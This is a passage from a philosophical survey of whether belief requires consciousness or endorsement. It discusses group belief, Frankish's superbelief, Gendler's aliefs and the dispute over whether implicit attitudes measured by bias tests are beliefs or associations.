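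Ludwig believes that the principle is true but that Searle's argument for it fails. The argument needs the claim that an unconscious person's brain is not sufficient for her states to have aspectual shapes, and there are three ways to understand this:

- Nobody could deduce the aspectual shape from a description of the brain. This may be so, but the brain could still *cause* the state to have that shape, without any help from consciousness.
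- Brains never cause aspectual shapes. In that case conscious thoughts would not get theirs from the brain either, and Searle holds that they do.
- Brains cause aspectual shapes in conscious states but not in unconscious ones. This is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, adds that being able to become conscious does not let a state keep its aspectual shape in the way that being conscious does. If Lois is asleep and only her brain is there to determine how she thinks of Superman, it is hard to see how the possibility of a later conscious thought could help determine it.

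### Whether a group can have beliefs

A company may declare that a product is safe and act accordingly. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something even if every member believes the opposite. She and other defenders of group belief, such as Deborah Tollefsen and Christian List, doubt or deny that groups have experiences of their own. Overgaard and Salice (2019) argue in *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis* that groups cannot have beliefs without having experiences.

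They start from the truism that to believe something is to take it to be true. They call this "Endorsement", but they don't mean considered approval, since a person can endorse in their sense a belief that she deplores and is trying to lose. They then ask what taking something to be true consists in, and reject three answers:

- **Representing it as so.** Someone who assumes a claim in order to refute it represents it as so without taking it to be true.
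- **Being disposed to draw conclusions from it.** Someone working out what a theory implies does this whether or not she accepts the theory.
- **Being disposed to act on it.** In an example from William Alston, a military commander has no reliable reports and must move his troops. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives orders to suit, but he may have no settled view about where the enemy is.

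Overgaard and Salice conclude that taking something to be true consists at least partly in a disposition to consciously judge it true, and that it hardly makes sense to deny this. If a claim would not seem true to a woman under any circumstances, even when she is alert, her memory is working well and she considers the claim as carefully as she can, she surely does not take it to be true.

Their case against the alternatives is weaker than it looks, because they consider each one separately. The commander acts on his assumption, but he adopted it because he had to do something, and he would probably not be surprised to learn that it was false. A functionalist can say, without mentioning how anything feels to the commander, that his assumption is not a belief because it lacks the full causal role of one.

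Repressed beliefs seem to be a counterexample to the requirement, since psychoanalysts suppose that people have them but cannot bring them to mind. Overgaard and Salice reply that repression may only mask the disposition to judge. If repression instead removes the disposition whenever the person starts to think about the subject, they accept that she stops having the belief for that time. This is awkward for anyone who takes repression seriously, because the belief would disappear just when it was supposedly causing trouble.

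Gilbert could reply that group beliefs are a different kind of belief and need not meet the conditions for individual ones. Overgaard and Salice answer with a principle of parity, on which features that are enough for belief in a group should be enough in a person too, unless some relevant difference prevents it. They think that subdoxastic states, such as a speaker's stored rules of grammar, would then count as beliefs. But a defender of group belief could choose conditions that stored grammar doesn't meet. A company can state its view of a product, reason from it in a meeting and reverse it after a bad test result, and speakers can do none of this with their stored rules. Access consciousness involves these powers, and List says that groups certainly have it.

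Overgaard and Salice reply that access consciousness is not enough for conscious judgement, because an access-conscious content is ready for use but need not be in use. If Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole, but this content is merely ready for use, he is not yet thinking about penguins. Adding a second state that represents the first would not help if it too were merely ready for use. They suggest that the missing ingredient is experience, but admit that they have not ruled out every alternative. One obvious alternative is that the content must be in use. A board that puts a product's safety on its agenda and reasons from the test results is using the content, and we can describe what it does without mentioning experience. Overgaard and Salice also suggest, more tentatively, that nothing without experiences could have access consciousness, but they rest this on intuition.

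### Carruthers on unconscious judgement

Peter Carruthers denies that judgements are ever conscious. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, he says that conscious reflection consists entirely of sensory-like events, such as images, memories of past episodes and inner speech. On his view, beliefs, goals and decisions operate in the background and select these events. A person who hears herself say inwardly "I'll do it now" instantly takes the words to express a decision, so she has the impression of being conscious of the decision itself.

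In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, Carruthers (2011) describes the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, according to which people learn their own thoughts by interpreting sensory evidence, much as they learn what others think. In an interview with Scientific American, he agrees that people are conscious of their thoughts if "thoughts" means inner speech and imagery. But he says that thoughts in his stricter sense, such as judgements and decisions, are abstract events that never enter working memory, the small store of things a person is keeping in mind.

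If Carruthers is right, no belief ever appears in a conscious judgement, so a philosopher who kept Smithies's requirement would have to conclude that nobody believes anything. She might instead require only that a belief be able to produce inner speech or images that express it. But the inner sentence "The shop is shut" may express a belief or be a line that an actor is rehearsing. It would express a belief because of the unconscious state behind it and what that state does, so the sentence would be a sign of the belief, not what makes the state a belief.

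Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers has not established that people never consciously decide to act. Smithies would also object that sensory events cannot explain the difference he finds between judging and suspending judgement. Malmgren's failure to find an experience of judging fits Carruthers's view but doesn't establish it, because a judgement could be conscious in the access sense without a feeling of its own.

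### What access secures and what needs experience

Block imagined a "super-blindsighter", who has no visual experience in part of her visual field but simply knows when there is an X there. She can report the X, reason from it and act on it. Real people with blindsight can do much less and mostly have to guess. Block also cites a patient who could read words in a small part of his visual field but regarded himself as blind and had no experience of seeing them. Such cases suggest that a visual state can be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious, although these people have other experiences.

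Smithies denies that unconscious vision justifies anyone's beliefs. A person with blindsight who learns that her guesses are reliable can reason that she is inclined to guess "X" and is usually right, so there is probably an X. On his account, her evidence is the inclination to guess and her past success. This explanation fits the super-blindsighter less well, since she does not seem to infer anything from her guesses.

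| State | Available for reasoning, report and action | Able to surface in experience |
|---|---|---|
| The sleeper's belief about her sister, once she wakes | Yes | Yes, unless Carruthers is right about judgement |
| An adult's stored rule of grammar | No | No |
| The unconscious doctor's diagnosis | Yes, if access does not depend on experience | No |
| A company's view that its product is safe | Yes, on List's account | No, if groups have no experiences |

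Requiring only that a belief's content be accessible would preserve most of what the strict requirement is meant to protect. A person can put an accessible content into words, defend it when challenged and use it as a premise. If she can also change her mind by deliberating, she meets something close to both of Malmgren's conditions. Access could also explain why Stich's two marks of belief go together, which he suspected was no accident, because a content available for reasoning in general is already at least partly integrated. Stored grammar is not available in this way, so one can deny that it is a belief without taking a view on experience.

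Phenomenal consciousness is needed for anything that consists in an experience, such as a feeling of confidence. It is also needed if Smithies is right that only states tied to experience are open to rational criticism. The unconscious doctor can report its diagnosis, check its reasons and withdraw the diagnosis if they are bad, so access alone gives it every part of reflection except the experience. Smithies treats the link between experience and rationality as fundamental, so those who think that the duplicate could be unreasonable will need some reason beyond the two Chomsky cases to change their minds.

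## Endorsement, and theories that divide belief in two

Endorsing a thought is different from being conscious of it. A man out for a walk may keep thinking that he left the oven on, even though he remembers turning it off and would say it is off if asked. A woman who concluded long ago that a colleague takes credit for other people's work may seldom think about it, but would stand by that conclusion if someone raised the subject. "Endorsement" here means a commitment that other people can ask the subject to answer for, whereas Overgaard and Salice use the word for simply taking something to be true.

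### Settling a question

Pamela Hieronymi, Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle connect belief with this kind of commitment. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) uses it to distinguish believing that the butler is guilty from supposing so for the sake of argument. A believer is open to questions and criticisms that do not apply to someone who is only supposing. For example, others can ask her what shows that the butler did it and how this fits with the rest of what she thinks.

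In *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), Hieronymi explains when it makes sense to ask someone "Why?" She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared this to asking how much money a person has in her pocket. "None" is a good answer, but if the person has no pockets, the question rests on a false assumption. Likewise, "Why do you believe that?" makes sense even if the believer has no reasons. Hieronymi proposes that the question instead assumes she has settled for herself whether the thing is so. On this view, a believer must have settled a question, such as whether the butler did it, and others must be entitled to ask for her reasons.

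Hieronymi does not require the believer to have consciously considered the question, because settling it just means coming to have the belief. The believer's reasons don't have to be impressive either, and "There is a reason, but I can't remember it" is sometimes enough. The view still does not count an adult's stored rule of grammar as a belief, because an ordinary speaker has no answer to whether the rule is correct, and it would make no sense to ask her why she thinks it is.

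But the view does not clearly exclude Sheryl, the woman in Helton's example who cannot revise her view that the market is on Fridays because of a brain lesion. She has settled which day the market is on, and her friends can rightly ask her why she thinks so. Hieronymi says that someone who sees that her reasons are inadequate will give up the belief insofar as she is rational, so someone who is not fully rational might keep it. Being answerable for a belief and being able to revise it therefore seem to be separate conditions.

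Hieronymi also explains how people can be answerable for beliefs that they can't adopt at will. Suppose that a man's life depends on his convincing a court that the butler is innocent, and he is a terrible liar. He has an excellent reason to *want* to believe in the butler's innocence, but it bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether the butler is innocent. He can therefore find the reason completely convincing and still think the butler guilty. If he found the evidence of innocence convincing, he would already believe it. Hieronymi concludes that a belief is the person's own answer to a question about the world, and that this explains both why people can't believe at will and why they are answerable for their beliefs.

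One difficulty is that people often say things like "I believe the shop shuts at six, but I'd better check", which is an ordinary use of "believe" even though the speaker has not settled the question. Hieronymi could reply that the speaker believes only that the shop *probably* shuts at six. Another difficulty is how far the view extends, since nobody can ask a chimpanzee why it thinks the food is in the box. Hieronymi introduces answerability as a feature of belief in "self-reflective, language-using creatures like us", so she need not deny that chimpanzees have beliefs of some other sort. If answerability were part of what belief is in every creature, chimpanzees would have no beliefs.

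Moran asks how people know what they believe. A woman asked whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Moran takes this to mean that in answering she makes up her mind, or stands by a view she already holds, and does not report on herself as an observer would. Gwynne (2020) agrees with Moran and Boyle that such self-knowledge is connected to the capacity for rational agency, but thinks it also involves an inference. When the woman consciously judges that it will rain, she gains the premise "I judge that it will rain", from which she can infer that she believes it.

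Boyle applies the idea to standing beliefs. He objects to the view that a belief is a state which merely stores the result of an earlier judgement, because a person's agency could then only "touch" her beliefs "at their edges". He thinks she exercises her agency in believing itself, so she can remain committed without making new judgements. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* replies that Boyle and Hieronymi attack a caricature that no defender of beliefs as states would explicitly accept, and that Boyle and Hieronymi have not moved far enough from the standard view.

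### Four theories and an icy road

Some philosophers accept two kinds of belief, one with stricter requirements than the other. An example helps to compare their theories. On a winter morning, a driver brakes gently before she notices anything wrong with the road. A moment later she sees a sheen on the tarmac and judges that the road is icy. If the braking was only a reflex, it gives little reason to say that she already believed anything about the road. But suppose she had also begun to steer more carefully and keep further from the car ahead, as someone would if they thought the road was slippery and wanted to get home safely.

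Dennett would explain all this by a belief, since he thinks that beliefs and desires predict what people and animals do. He distinguishes belief from *opinion*, which Frankish (2007) describes in *If You Want My Opinion* as a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. The driver forms an opinion when she commits herself to "The road is icy", perhaps because a passenger asks why she has slowed down. Animals have beliefs but no opinions. Dennett holds that opinions show only in what people say, so on his view the driver's belief, not her opinion, still keeps her speed down after she has spoken.

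L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from *acceptance*. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one attends to the matter. The driver may therefore believe that the road is icy before she notices the ice, provided that she would feel it was icy if she thought about it. To accept something is to have or adopt a policy of including it among one's premises "for deciding what to do or think in a particular context" (quoted in *Mind and Supermind*). If the radio warned of ice but the road looked dry to her, the driver could decide to treat it as icy until she got home, without feeling that it was. Cohen regards acceptance as voluntary and all-or-nothing, and belief as involuntary and a matter of degree.

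In *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish distinguishes basic belief from superbelief. The driver's basic belief is a disposition to behave as would make sense if the road were slippery. It is not conscious and can be stronger or weaker. She has a superbelief if she adopts a policy of using "The road is icy" as a premise in her conscious reasoning. She might reason that the road is icy and the hill is steep, so she should go home through the valley. Frankish thinks this slower reasoning is useful when quick, automatic processes fail to find a solution. He also holds that superbeliefs depend on the basic mind. The driver's policy consists in her basic attitudes, including her desire to keep to it. In Toribio's terms, superbeliefs supervene on basic beliefs, which means that a person's superbeliefs can't change unless something at the basic level changes too.

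Ernest Sosa divides belief into functional and judgemental belief. A functional belief may be just a disposition to affirm something, which the driver could have before she notices the ice. In a judgement, she affirms it intentionally and tries to get it right. According to Sosa, she also aims for her affirmation to be *apt*, that is, correct because of her competence and not by luck. This is supposed to distinguish judging from guessing, since a contestant who guesses in a quiz hopes to be right but isn't relying on her competence. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* argues that judgement need only aim at correctness, and that Sosa's argument from guessing fails to show otherwise. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa allows that a mind can reflect on itself subconsciously, and he treats conscious reflection as a further degree.

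| Theory | Modest kind | Demanding kind, and what marks it | Does the demanding kind need language or consciousness? | Which kind is "belief"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Belief | Opinion: commitment to the truth of a sentence | Language, and reflection | The modest kind |
| Cohen | Belief | Acceptance: a policy of using something as a premise | Cohen's definition mentions neither | The modest kind |
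| Frankish | Basic belief | Superbelief: a policy of using something as a premise in conscious reasoning | Consciousness; often language too | Both |
| Sosa | Functional belief | Judgemental belief: intentional affirmation that aims to be apt | Reflection can be subconscious | Both |

### Whether there are two kinds

These theories explain why both strict and permissive philosophers seem to be right. Someone who says that a chimpanzee believes the food is in the box is using the modest concept, while someone who says that a believer must be able to defend her view is using the demanding one. Frankish points out that psychologists have already split the everyday concept of memory into several kinds, such as long-term and short-term memory, and he expects something similar to happen to belief. People who mainly want to predict what others will do have little need for such distinctions, so it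 would not be surprising if ordinary speech used one word for two states.

But even a demanding kind of belief need not be based on evidence. According to Frankish's *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011), a sincere avowal by someone who understands what she is saying is normally enough for the conscious kind, however she formed the belief. A patient who avows that an impostor has replaced his wife can therefore have a belief of this kind. Such a belief meets the requirement of conscious endorsement but does little to meet Helton's, so a philosopher who requires both would still have to add a condition about evidence.

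It is also unclear why there should be exactly two kinds. Lisa Bortolotti asked why being conscious, being under a person's control and being all-or-nothing should go together. Frankish replied that they do not have to, but that two states, each with its own group of features, best explain how people use the word "belief". The driver's judgement does not fit neatly into either group. It is conscious, but she did not choose it, because it struck her that the road was icy once she saw the sheen. Frankish could say that she has no superbelief until she commits herself to reasoning from this judgement, but then he still has to explain what kind of state the judgement is. The philosopher Nolfi has also questioned whether Sosa's division is well founded.

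If there are two kinds of belief, they must affect each other. The driver's considered judgement about the ice seems to be what makes her take the valley road, and Dennett's view makes this hard to understand. Frankish disagrees with Dennett partly for this reason, and his own theory explains it better. On this theory, the driver acts on her superbelief because she has a strong basic desire to carry out the policies she has adopted. Stronger desires can override this one, which may explain why a man who says his wife is an impostor does not leave her. A superbelief can also gradually produce a basic belief with the same content, as the person gets into the habit of acting on it.

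Critics can question whether a policy of reasoning is a belief. A lawyer may adopt the premise that her client is innocent while being sure that he is guilty. Frankish agrees that she does not believe he is innocent, because she adopted the premise for professional reasons and drops it when she goes home. He counts a policy as a belief only if it holds in every context and the person typically adopted it to get at the truth. He suggests that some delusions may be more like the lawyer's premise, if patients adopt them to meet an emotional need. The same conviction could then be a belief in one patient and not in another, depending on motives that neither is aware of.

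Alston raises a more basic problem in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. He says that believing something already includes being disposed to use it as a premise. In his view, acceptance brings most of the same dispositions as belief, but not the tendency to *feel* that the thing is so. He therefore sees no point in accepting what one already firmly believes. Once the driver is sure that the road is icy, she will take the ice into account when choosing her route, without adopting any policy. A review of *Mind and Supermind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises Frankish's discussion of premises but similarly says that little is gained by adding a second level of mind.

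Alston's example of acceptance also causes trouble for the view that answerability is enough for belief. He describes a philosopher who finds the case for free will stronger than the case against it, but has too many doubts to believe in it outright. She announces it as her position, defends it against objections and draws conclusions from it. Other people can ask her for her reasons. Hieronymi could reply that the philosopher has settled only which position to defend, not whether people have free will. This seems fair, but it means that being willing to answer for a claim isn't enough to show that someone believes it.

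### Boyle's objection to additive theories

Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, objects to a way of thinking that may lie behind the whole division. An additive theory first explains how a creature perceives and desires without mentioning reason. It then adds rational thought as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates the beliefs and actions that result. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, describes reason on such a theory as a distinct "layer" of the mind. Boyle thinks that additive theories face two problems like those of Cartesian dualism, the view that mind and body are separate substances:

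- **The interaction problem.** If perception and desire are independent of reason, it is hard to explain how they can interact with it in the right way. What the driver sees should give her a *reason* to think that the road is icy, which is more than setting off a thought about ice.
- **The unity problem.** If the driver's reason oversees an animal that perceives and desires, she needs some explanation of why she can say "I saw the ice" and not "It saw the ice", as she might of a horse she was riding.

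Boyle's alternative is a *transformative* theory, according to which being rational changes what it is to perceive and desire. A person's perception would then differ in kind from a chimpanzee's, rather than being the same capacity with reflection added.

Frankish can partly answer the interaction problem, because he builds the conscious level out of basic beliefs and desires, so it is not independent of them. The unity problem is harder for him. He holds that people speak about their own minds with special authority only when they speak about their superbeliefs, so the driver has no such authority over the basic belief that made her brake. He may be right about this belief. If she had not noticed the ice, she would have to work out why she had braked, much as her passenger would. Boyle's objection is more convincing for an ordinary perceptual belief, such as the belief that there is a lorry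 ahead, because the driver does not find out that she believes this by watching herself drive.

The transformative theory has its own problem with animals. The talk abstract *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense that people do, they do not perceive at all. The conclusion that they do not perceive is hard to accept, since a chimpanzee plainly sees the box it reaches for. The same argument would be weaker against a transformative theory of belief, because it is disputed whether chimpanzees have beliefs. But such a theory would still have to explain what a chimpanzee's state has in common with a person's belief when both lead to searching in the same place.

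Boyle has since moved some way towards an additive view of reflection. Roessler explains in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* that Boyle's later book, *Transparency and Reflection*, treats a basic form of self-awareness as essential to a human mind but the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler questions whether this fits with the rest of Boyle's view. If it does, a person could presumably believe that a road is icy before she was able to reflect on the belief, though the belief would still involve the basic self-awareness.

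## Implicit attitudes and other states that guide action against avowed belief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet out from the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the ground. A visitor who walks out on it will sincerely say that it is safe, and she would probably not have stepped onto it if she doubted this. Yet she trembles, sweats and wants to get off. Marley-Payne discusses this case and two others in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Many white Americans sincerely say that Black people are as trustworthy as anyone else, but they stand further away from them in conversation and make less eye contact. A commuter called Ben has heard that his usual bridge is closed and tells people he will take another route, but he still sets off towards the bridge in the morning.

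Each of these people seems to have two conflicting states, one that shows in what they say and consciously judge, and another that shows in the rest of their behaviour. The second state is a better candidate for belief than a stored rule of grammar, because it guides the behaviour of the whole person. Ben brings his dry cleaning because the cleaner's is on the old route, and if he wants a bagel he changes course to pass the deli. The state that sends him towards the bridge combines with his other aims much as a belief would.

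### Gendler's aliefs

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that the visitor on the Skywalk believes she is safe but *alieves* something else. On Gendler's tentative definition, an alief typically consists of a representation, a feeling and the readying of a movement, linked by association. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off all three together, whether or not she is aware of it. The visitor's alief consists of the look of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to retreat.

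Gendler first rules out more familiar explanations. The visitor isn't deceiving herself, since she readily admits that the walkway is safe. She isn't gambling either, or she would feel lucky when she stepped off. Nor has she forgotten that the floor is solid, or she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.

Gendler denies that aliefs are beliefs mainly because beliefs change as soon as a person's overall evidence changes. If the staff told the visitor that the glass had cracked, she would immediately stop believing she was safe. But their assurances that the glass is sound don't stop her trembling.

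Gendler also denies that having an alief involves regarding anything as true. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles. They then labelled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and preferred a drink sweetened from the first. They knew that both bottles held sugar, and the second label was consistent with that. If she is right, aliefs are not beliefs even on a permissive view, because believing something involves at least taking it to be true.

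### Whether avowed beliefs do any better

Marley-Payne replies that the states behind speech don't fully meet Gendler's standard either. A baseball fielder can run to where the ball will land but can't say where that is, so only the state that guides his running responds to the sight of the ball. A student may accept that there are different sizes of infinity only after reading a proof several times, so avowed beliefs don't always change immediately. A weaker standard, on which a belief need only respond to *some* evidence, would probably count the visitor's fear as a belief. The sight of the drop causes the fear, and it might fade if she jumped up and down and saw the glass hold.

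Marley-Payne makes a similar point about inferential integration. Most people can spell "deny", but many can't say whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny". By contrast, in the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then attacked the other side. He had no time to deliberate, but he drew on what he knew of Nadal's speed as well as on the flight of the ball. Marley-Payne concludes that any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action in the right way is a belief.

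Marley-Payne is right that neither kind of state is perfect, but it doesn't follow that they are equally imperfect. The student is slow because the proof is hard, whereas the visitor keeps trembling despite a fact she fully accepts. Her fear might also fade through mere habituation, which would not be the rational revision Helton requires. Marley-Payne's argument works better for Ben, who will turn back when he sees a diversion sign.

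In *Believe It or Not*, Thompson (2016) doubts that such conflicts require a new kind of state. The person might irrationally believe two contradictory things, or her mind might keep separate sets of beliefs. Thompson does not find it very mysterious that someone's professed judgement can conflict with one of her standing beliefs, and he warns that the reasons for introducing alief would also justify introducing many other states.

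Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no simple answer to what these people believe. He describes some attitudes as *in-between beliefs*, meaning that it is not quite accurate to say either that the person believes the thing or that she doesn't. This follows from his dispositionalism, because someone can have only some of the dispositions that usually go with a belief. Gendler replies that his examples, such as gradual forgetting and attitudes that vary with mood, are unlike hers. That seems true of the Skywalk visitor, whose confidence in the glass never wavers. But Schwitzgebel's verdict fits a man who avows racial equality yet regularly treats Black applicants as less able, since he lacks much of what people expect of someone who believes in equality.

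### Mandelbaum's unconscious beliefs

Psychologists call the states behind such unreflective bias *implicit attitudes*. They often measure these attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time measure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*. In one version, people press one key for Black faces and unpleasant words and another for white faces and pleasant words, and then the pairings switch. Most white Americans are faster with the first arrangement. The usual explanation is that they associate Black people with unpleasant things.

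Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs, with contents such as "Black men are dangerous", rather than associations. An association merely links two things in the mind, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, without describing either. On his account, the only ways to weaken such a link are to repeatedly present one thing without the other or to pair it with something that arouses the opposite feeling. Rational argument should have no direct effect, so an implicit attitude that responds to argument is not an association.

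Some of his best evidence comes from an experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues in 2005. Participants learned good or bad things about a stranger, and then learned whether that stranger liked or disliked a second stranger. A quick test of their automatic reactions measured their implicit attitudes to both strangers. If people just add up good and bad feelings, someone a nasty person dislikes should seem doubly bad, but if they reason that their enemy's enemy is their friend, that person should seem good.

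| First stranger | Attitude to the second stranger | Prediction if feelings add up | Prediction if people reason | Implicit attitude to the second stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Likes him | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Bad | Dislikes him | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Bad | Likes him | Roughly neutral | Negative | Negative |

Mandelbaum considers whether one association might suppress another. Suppression could explain why the second stranger doesn't seem bad when a bad person dislikes him, but not why he seems good.

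In another experiment, by Pablo Briñol and colleagues, students read strong or weak arguments for hiring more Black professors. One strong argument was that it would allow smaller classes at no extra cost, and one weak argument was that it would make the university look trendy. Both texts mentioned Black professors equally often and in a favourable light, but students who read the strong arguments showed more positive implicit attitudes towards Black people than those who read the weak ones.

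Mandelbaum recognises that some philosophers will refuse to call an unendorsed, unconscious state a belief, and he invites them to call it a "structured thought" instead. The new name would not affect his objection to the associative account, which is about what changes these states.

### Madva's test of logical form

Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, proposes a less demanding condition than responsiveness to evidence. He thinks a belief must be sensitive to the logical form of other thoughts, which means that it must:

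- respond differently to contents that differ in logic, such as "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason";
- respond similarly to contents that differ only in wording or word order.

A dogmatic person's beliefs can meet this condition, because she has to understand the evidence to explain it away. Madva also intends the condition to allow that infants and animals can have beliefs. But he thinks implicit attitudes fail it completely, and respond only to which things people see, hear or think of together, and in what order.

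He relies partly on a study by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan, in which participants saw four kinds of alien creature. One appeared just before a horrible scream began and another just before it stopped. The other two appeared just before a relaxing melody began or stopped. When asked, participants preferred the alien that stopped the scream to the one that started it. But on an implicit measure, they preferred both melody aliens to both scream aliens. Their implicit attitudes seemed to reflect which sound went with each alien, but not whether the alien started or stopped it.

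In 2008, Gawronski and colleagues found something similar with racial stereotypes. Practice affirming pairings that went against a stereotype reduced bias, but practice rejecting stereotypical pairings increased it. Madva admits that this is not a clean test, because no group affirmed the same pairings that another group rejected.

Researchers have tested Madva's second requirement much less. In one relevant study, participants had to press "shoot" whenever they saw someone with a gun. Those who had rehearsed "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot" were more accurate than those with no plan, but rehearsing "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun" made no difference. Madva suggests the order of the words may matter, since the task requires people to spot the gun before pressing the button. But he grants that the second sentence might just be harder to take in.

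He explains Briñol's results without supposing that implicit attitudes respond to arguments. If someone persuades you to stand up and your blood pressure falls, your blood pressure has not responded to the argument. Similarly, a strong argument may lead students to have many favourable thoughts about Black professors, and rehearsing these thoughts may change what the students associate with Black people. Briñol and colleagues also favour this explanation. When they asked participants to list their thoughts, the balance of positive and negative thoughts accounted for the effect.

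One could extend this reply to the enemy's enemy. A participant might consciously reason that the second stranger is probably decent, feel some warmth towards him, and come to associate the warmth with his face. Experiments can't rule this out just by showing that an implicit attitude matches what reasoning would produce. They would also have to show that the attitude forms without help from the person's conscious thoughts and feelings.

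### Levy's patchy endorsements

In *Am I A Racist?*, Levy takes a position between Mandelbaum and Madva. People will pay more for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but less if it has since been washed. Levy agrees with Mandelbaum that association can't explain the effect of washing, because people feel positively about clean laundry. But he denies that implicit attitudes are beliefs, because they have only a limited response to evidence and a limited role in inference. In the Rozin experiment, for example, the "not" in "not poison" seems to have had no effect.

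Levy calls these states "patchy endorsements", but in a comment on his blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he explains that they are endorsements only in the sense that their content is an assertion. The person need not have endorsed anything, so these states don't meet the requirement that the subject be committed to the content and answerable for it.

Unlike Madva, Levy thinks implicit attitudes are sensitive to some logical relations. If so, researchers should be able to find out which ones. Madva suggests comparing "Bob is a mailman and a murderer" with "Either Bob is a mailman or a murderer". He predicts that both sentences will produce similarly negative implicit attitudes, perhaps even in people who later learn that Bob is not a murderer.

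### Changing an impression with one fact

The associative account most naturally predicts that implicit attitudes change gradually, as pairings accumulate. On the propositional account, learning a single fact about a person can reverse an implicit attitude toward them, if the fact bears strongly enough on what they are like.

Some early experiments favoured the associative account. Robert Rydell and colleagues had people read statements about a man called Bob. Their stated opinions of him changed after 20 statements, but their implicit attitudes took about 100 to change. Aiden Gregg and colleagues described one new group as mostly good and another as mostly bad, then said they had mixed the two up. People reversed their stated opinions but not their implicit attitudes.

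Later experiments found much faster change. In *He Did What?* (2015), Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson told participants about many good things a man named Bob had done, and then that he had been convicted of molesting children. This one fact turned their implicit evaluations of him negative. This result doesn't clearly separate the two accounts, because a single shocking experience can also create an association. Mandelbaum notes, for example, that one bout of sickness can put a person off a food.

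Thomas Mann and Ferguson ran a better test in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015). Participants read that a man had broken into his neighbours' houses and taken "precious things". They later learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Their implicit evaluations of him went from negative to positive, but new information that did not change the meaning of the break-ins did not reverse them. This difference is hard to explain if implicit evaluations depend only on how many good and bad things people have heard about someone. But the reversal required some mental effort, so Madva could still say that conscious rethinking changed people's feelings and that their associations followed.

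In *Repeated Evaluative Pairings and Evaluative Statements*, Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji (2017) directly compared the two ways of learning. Some participants repeatedly saw members of a group alongside pleasant or unpleasant pictures, while others were only told that they would see such pairings. The statement shifted implicit attitudes more than the pairings did, and adding the pairings to the statement had little or no further effect. This counts against the view that implicit attitudes depend mainly on repeated experience.

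Madva complained in 2015 that researchers had not tested whether changes due to arguments or statements outlasted even a brief delay. Mann and Ferguson found that the reversal in their study was still present three days later, but it concerned a stranger whom participants had only just read about. Attitudes to real racial groups seem harder to change for long. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II* (2016), Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine interventions on 6,321 people. All nine reduced implicit racial bias immediately, but none of the reductions remained after a delay of several hours to several days.

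Training through repetition has sometimes had longer-lasting effects. Madva describes research in which people recovering from alcoholism practised avoiding pictures of alcohol in four 15-minute sessions. They were less likely to relapse over at least the following year, and a later study linked the benefit to more negative implicit attitudes to alcohol. This suggests that repetition may matter more for old attitudes than for new impressions, although the studies of race and alcohol differ too much to compare directly.

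Both kinds of process may be at work. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that even if some non-associative interventions reduce implicit bias, this would count against both the standard associative view and its recent rival. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, rejects the choice between associations and propositional attitudes and proposes that mental images are responsible for biased behaviour.

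### What a score shows about one person

All of these theories assume that the tests measure some state that a person has. Mandelbaum points out that different tests of implicit bias don't correlate highly with one another. For example, people's scores on the racial Implicit Association Test correlate only weakly with their errors in a weapon-identification task. He treats the tests as interchangeable for the sake of argument but thinks this may be a mistake.

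Scores on implicit attitude tests also change with circumstances. According to Madva, smokers show positive implicit attitudes to smoking when they need a cigarette and negative ones after smoking one, and racial bias scores fall when the experimenter is Black. The tests partly measure how well people control their responses, so tiredness can raise a score even if the underlying attitude stays the same. In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (2017), Gawronski and colleagues tested the same people twice, one to two months apart. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for comparable questionnaires. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position.

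Machery says in *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy* that philosophers, himself included, have been too credulous about science. He has also suggested that the tests reveal traits rather than attitudes. On that view, a biased person has a broad tendency to think and act in certain ways, as a timid person does, and bias need not involve a single state that is either a belief or an association.

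An unstable score can still be useful for comparing large groups, because chance variations tend to cancel out. But it is poor evidence of what one person believes, and even a more stable score would not show the content of her attitude. Someone might be quick to pair Black faces with unpleasant words because she unconsciously believes that Black people are bad, because she believes that society treats them badly, or because she merely associates the two.

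## Animals: arguments from language and experiments on evidence

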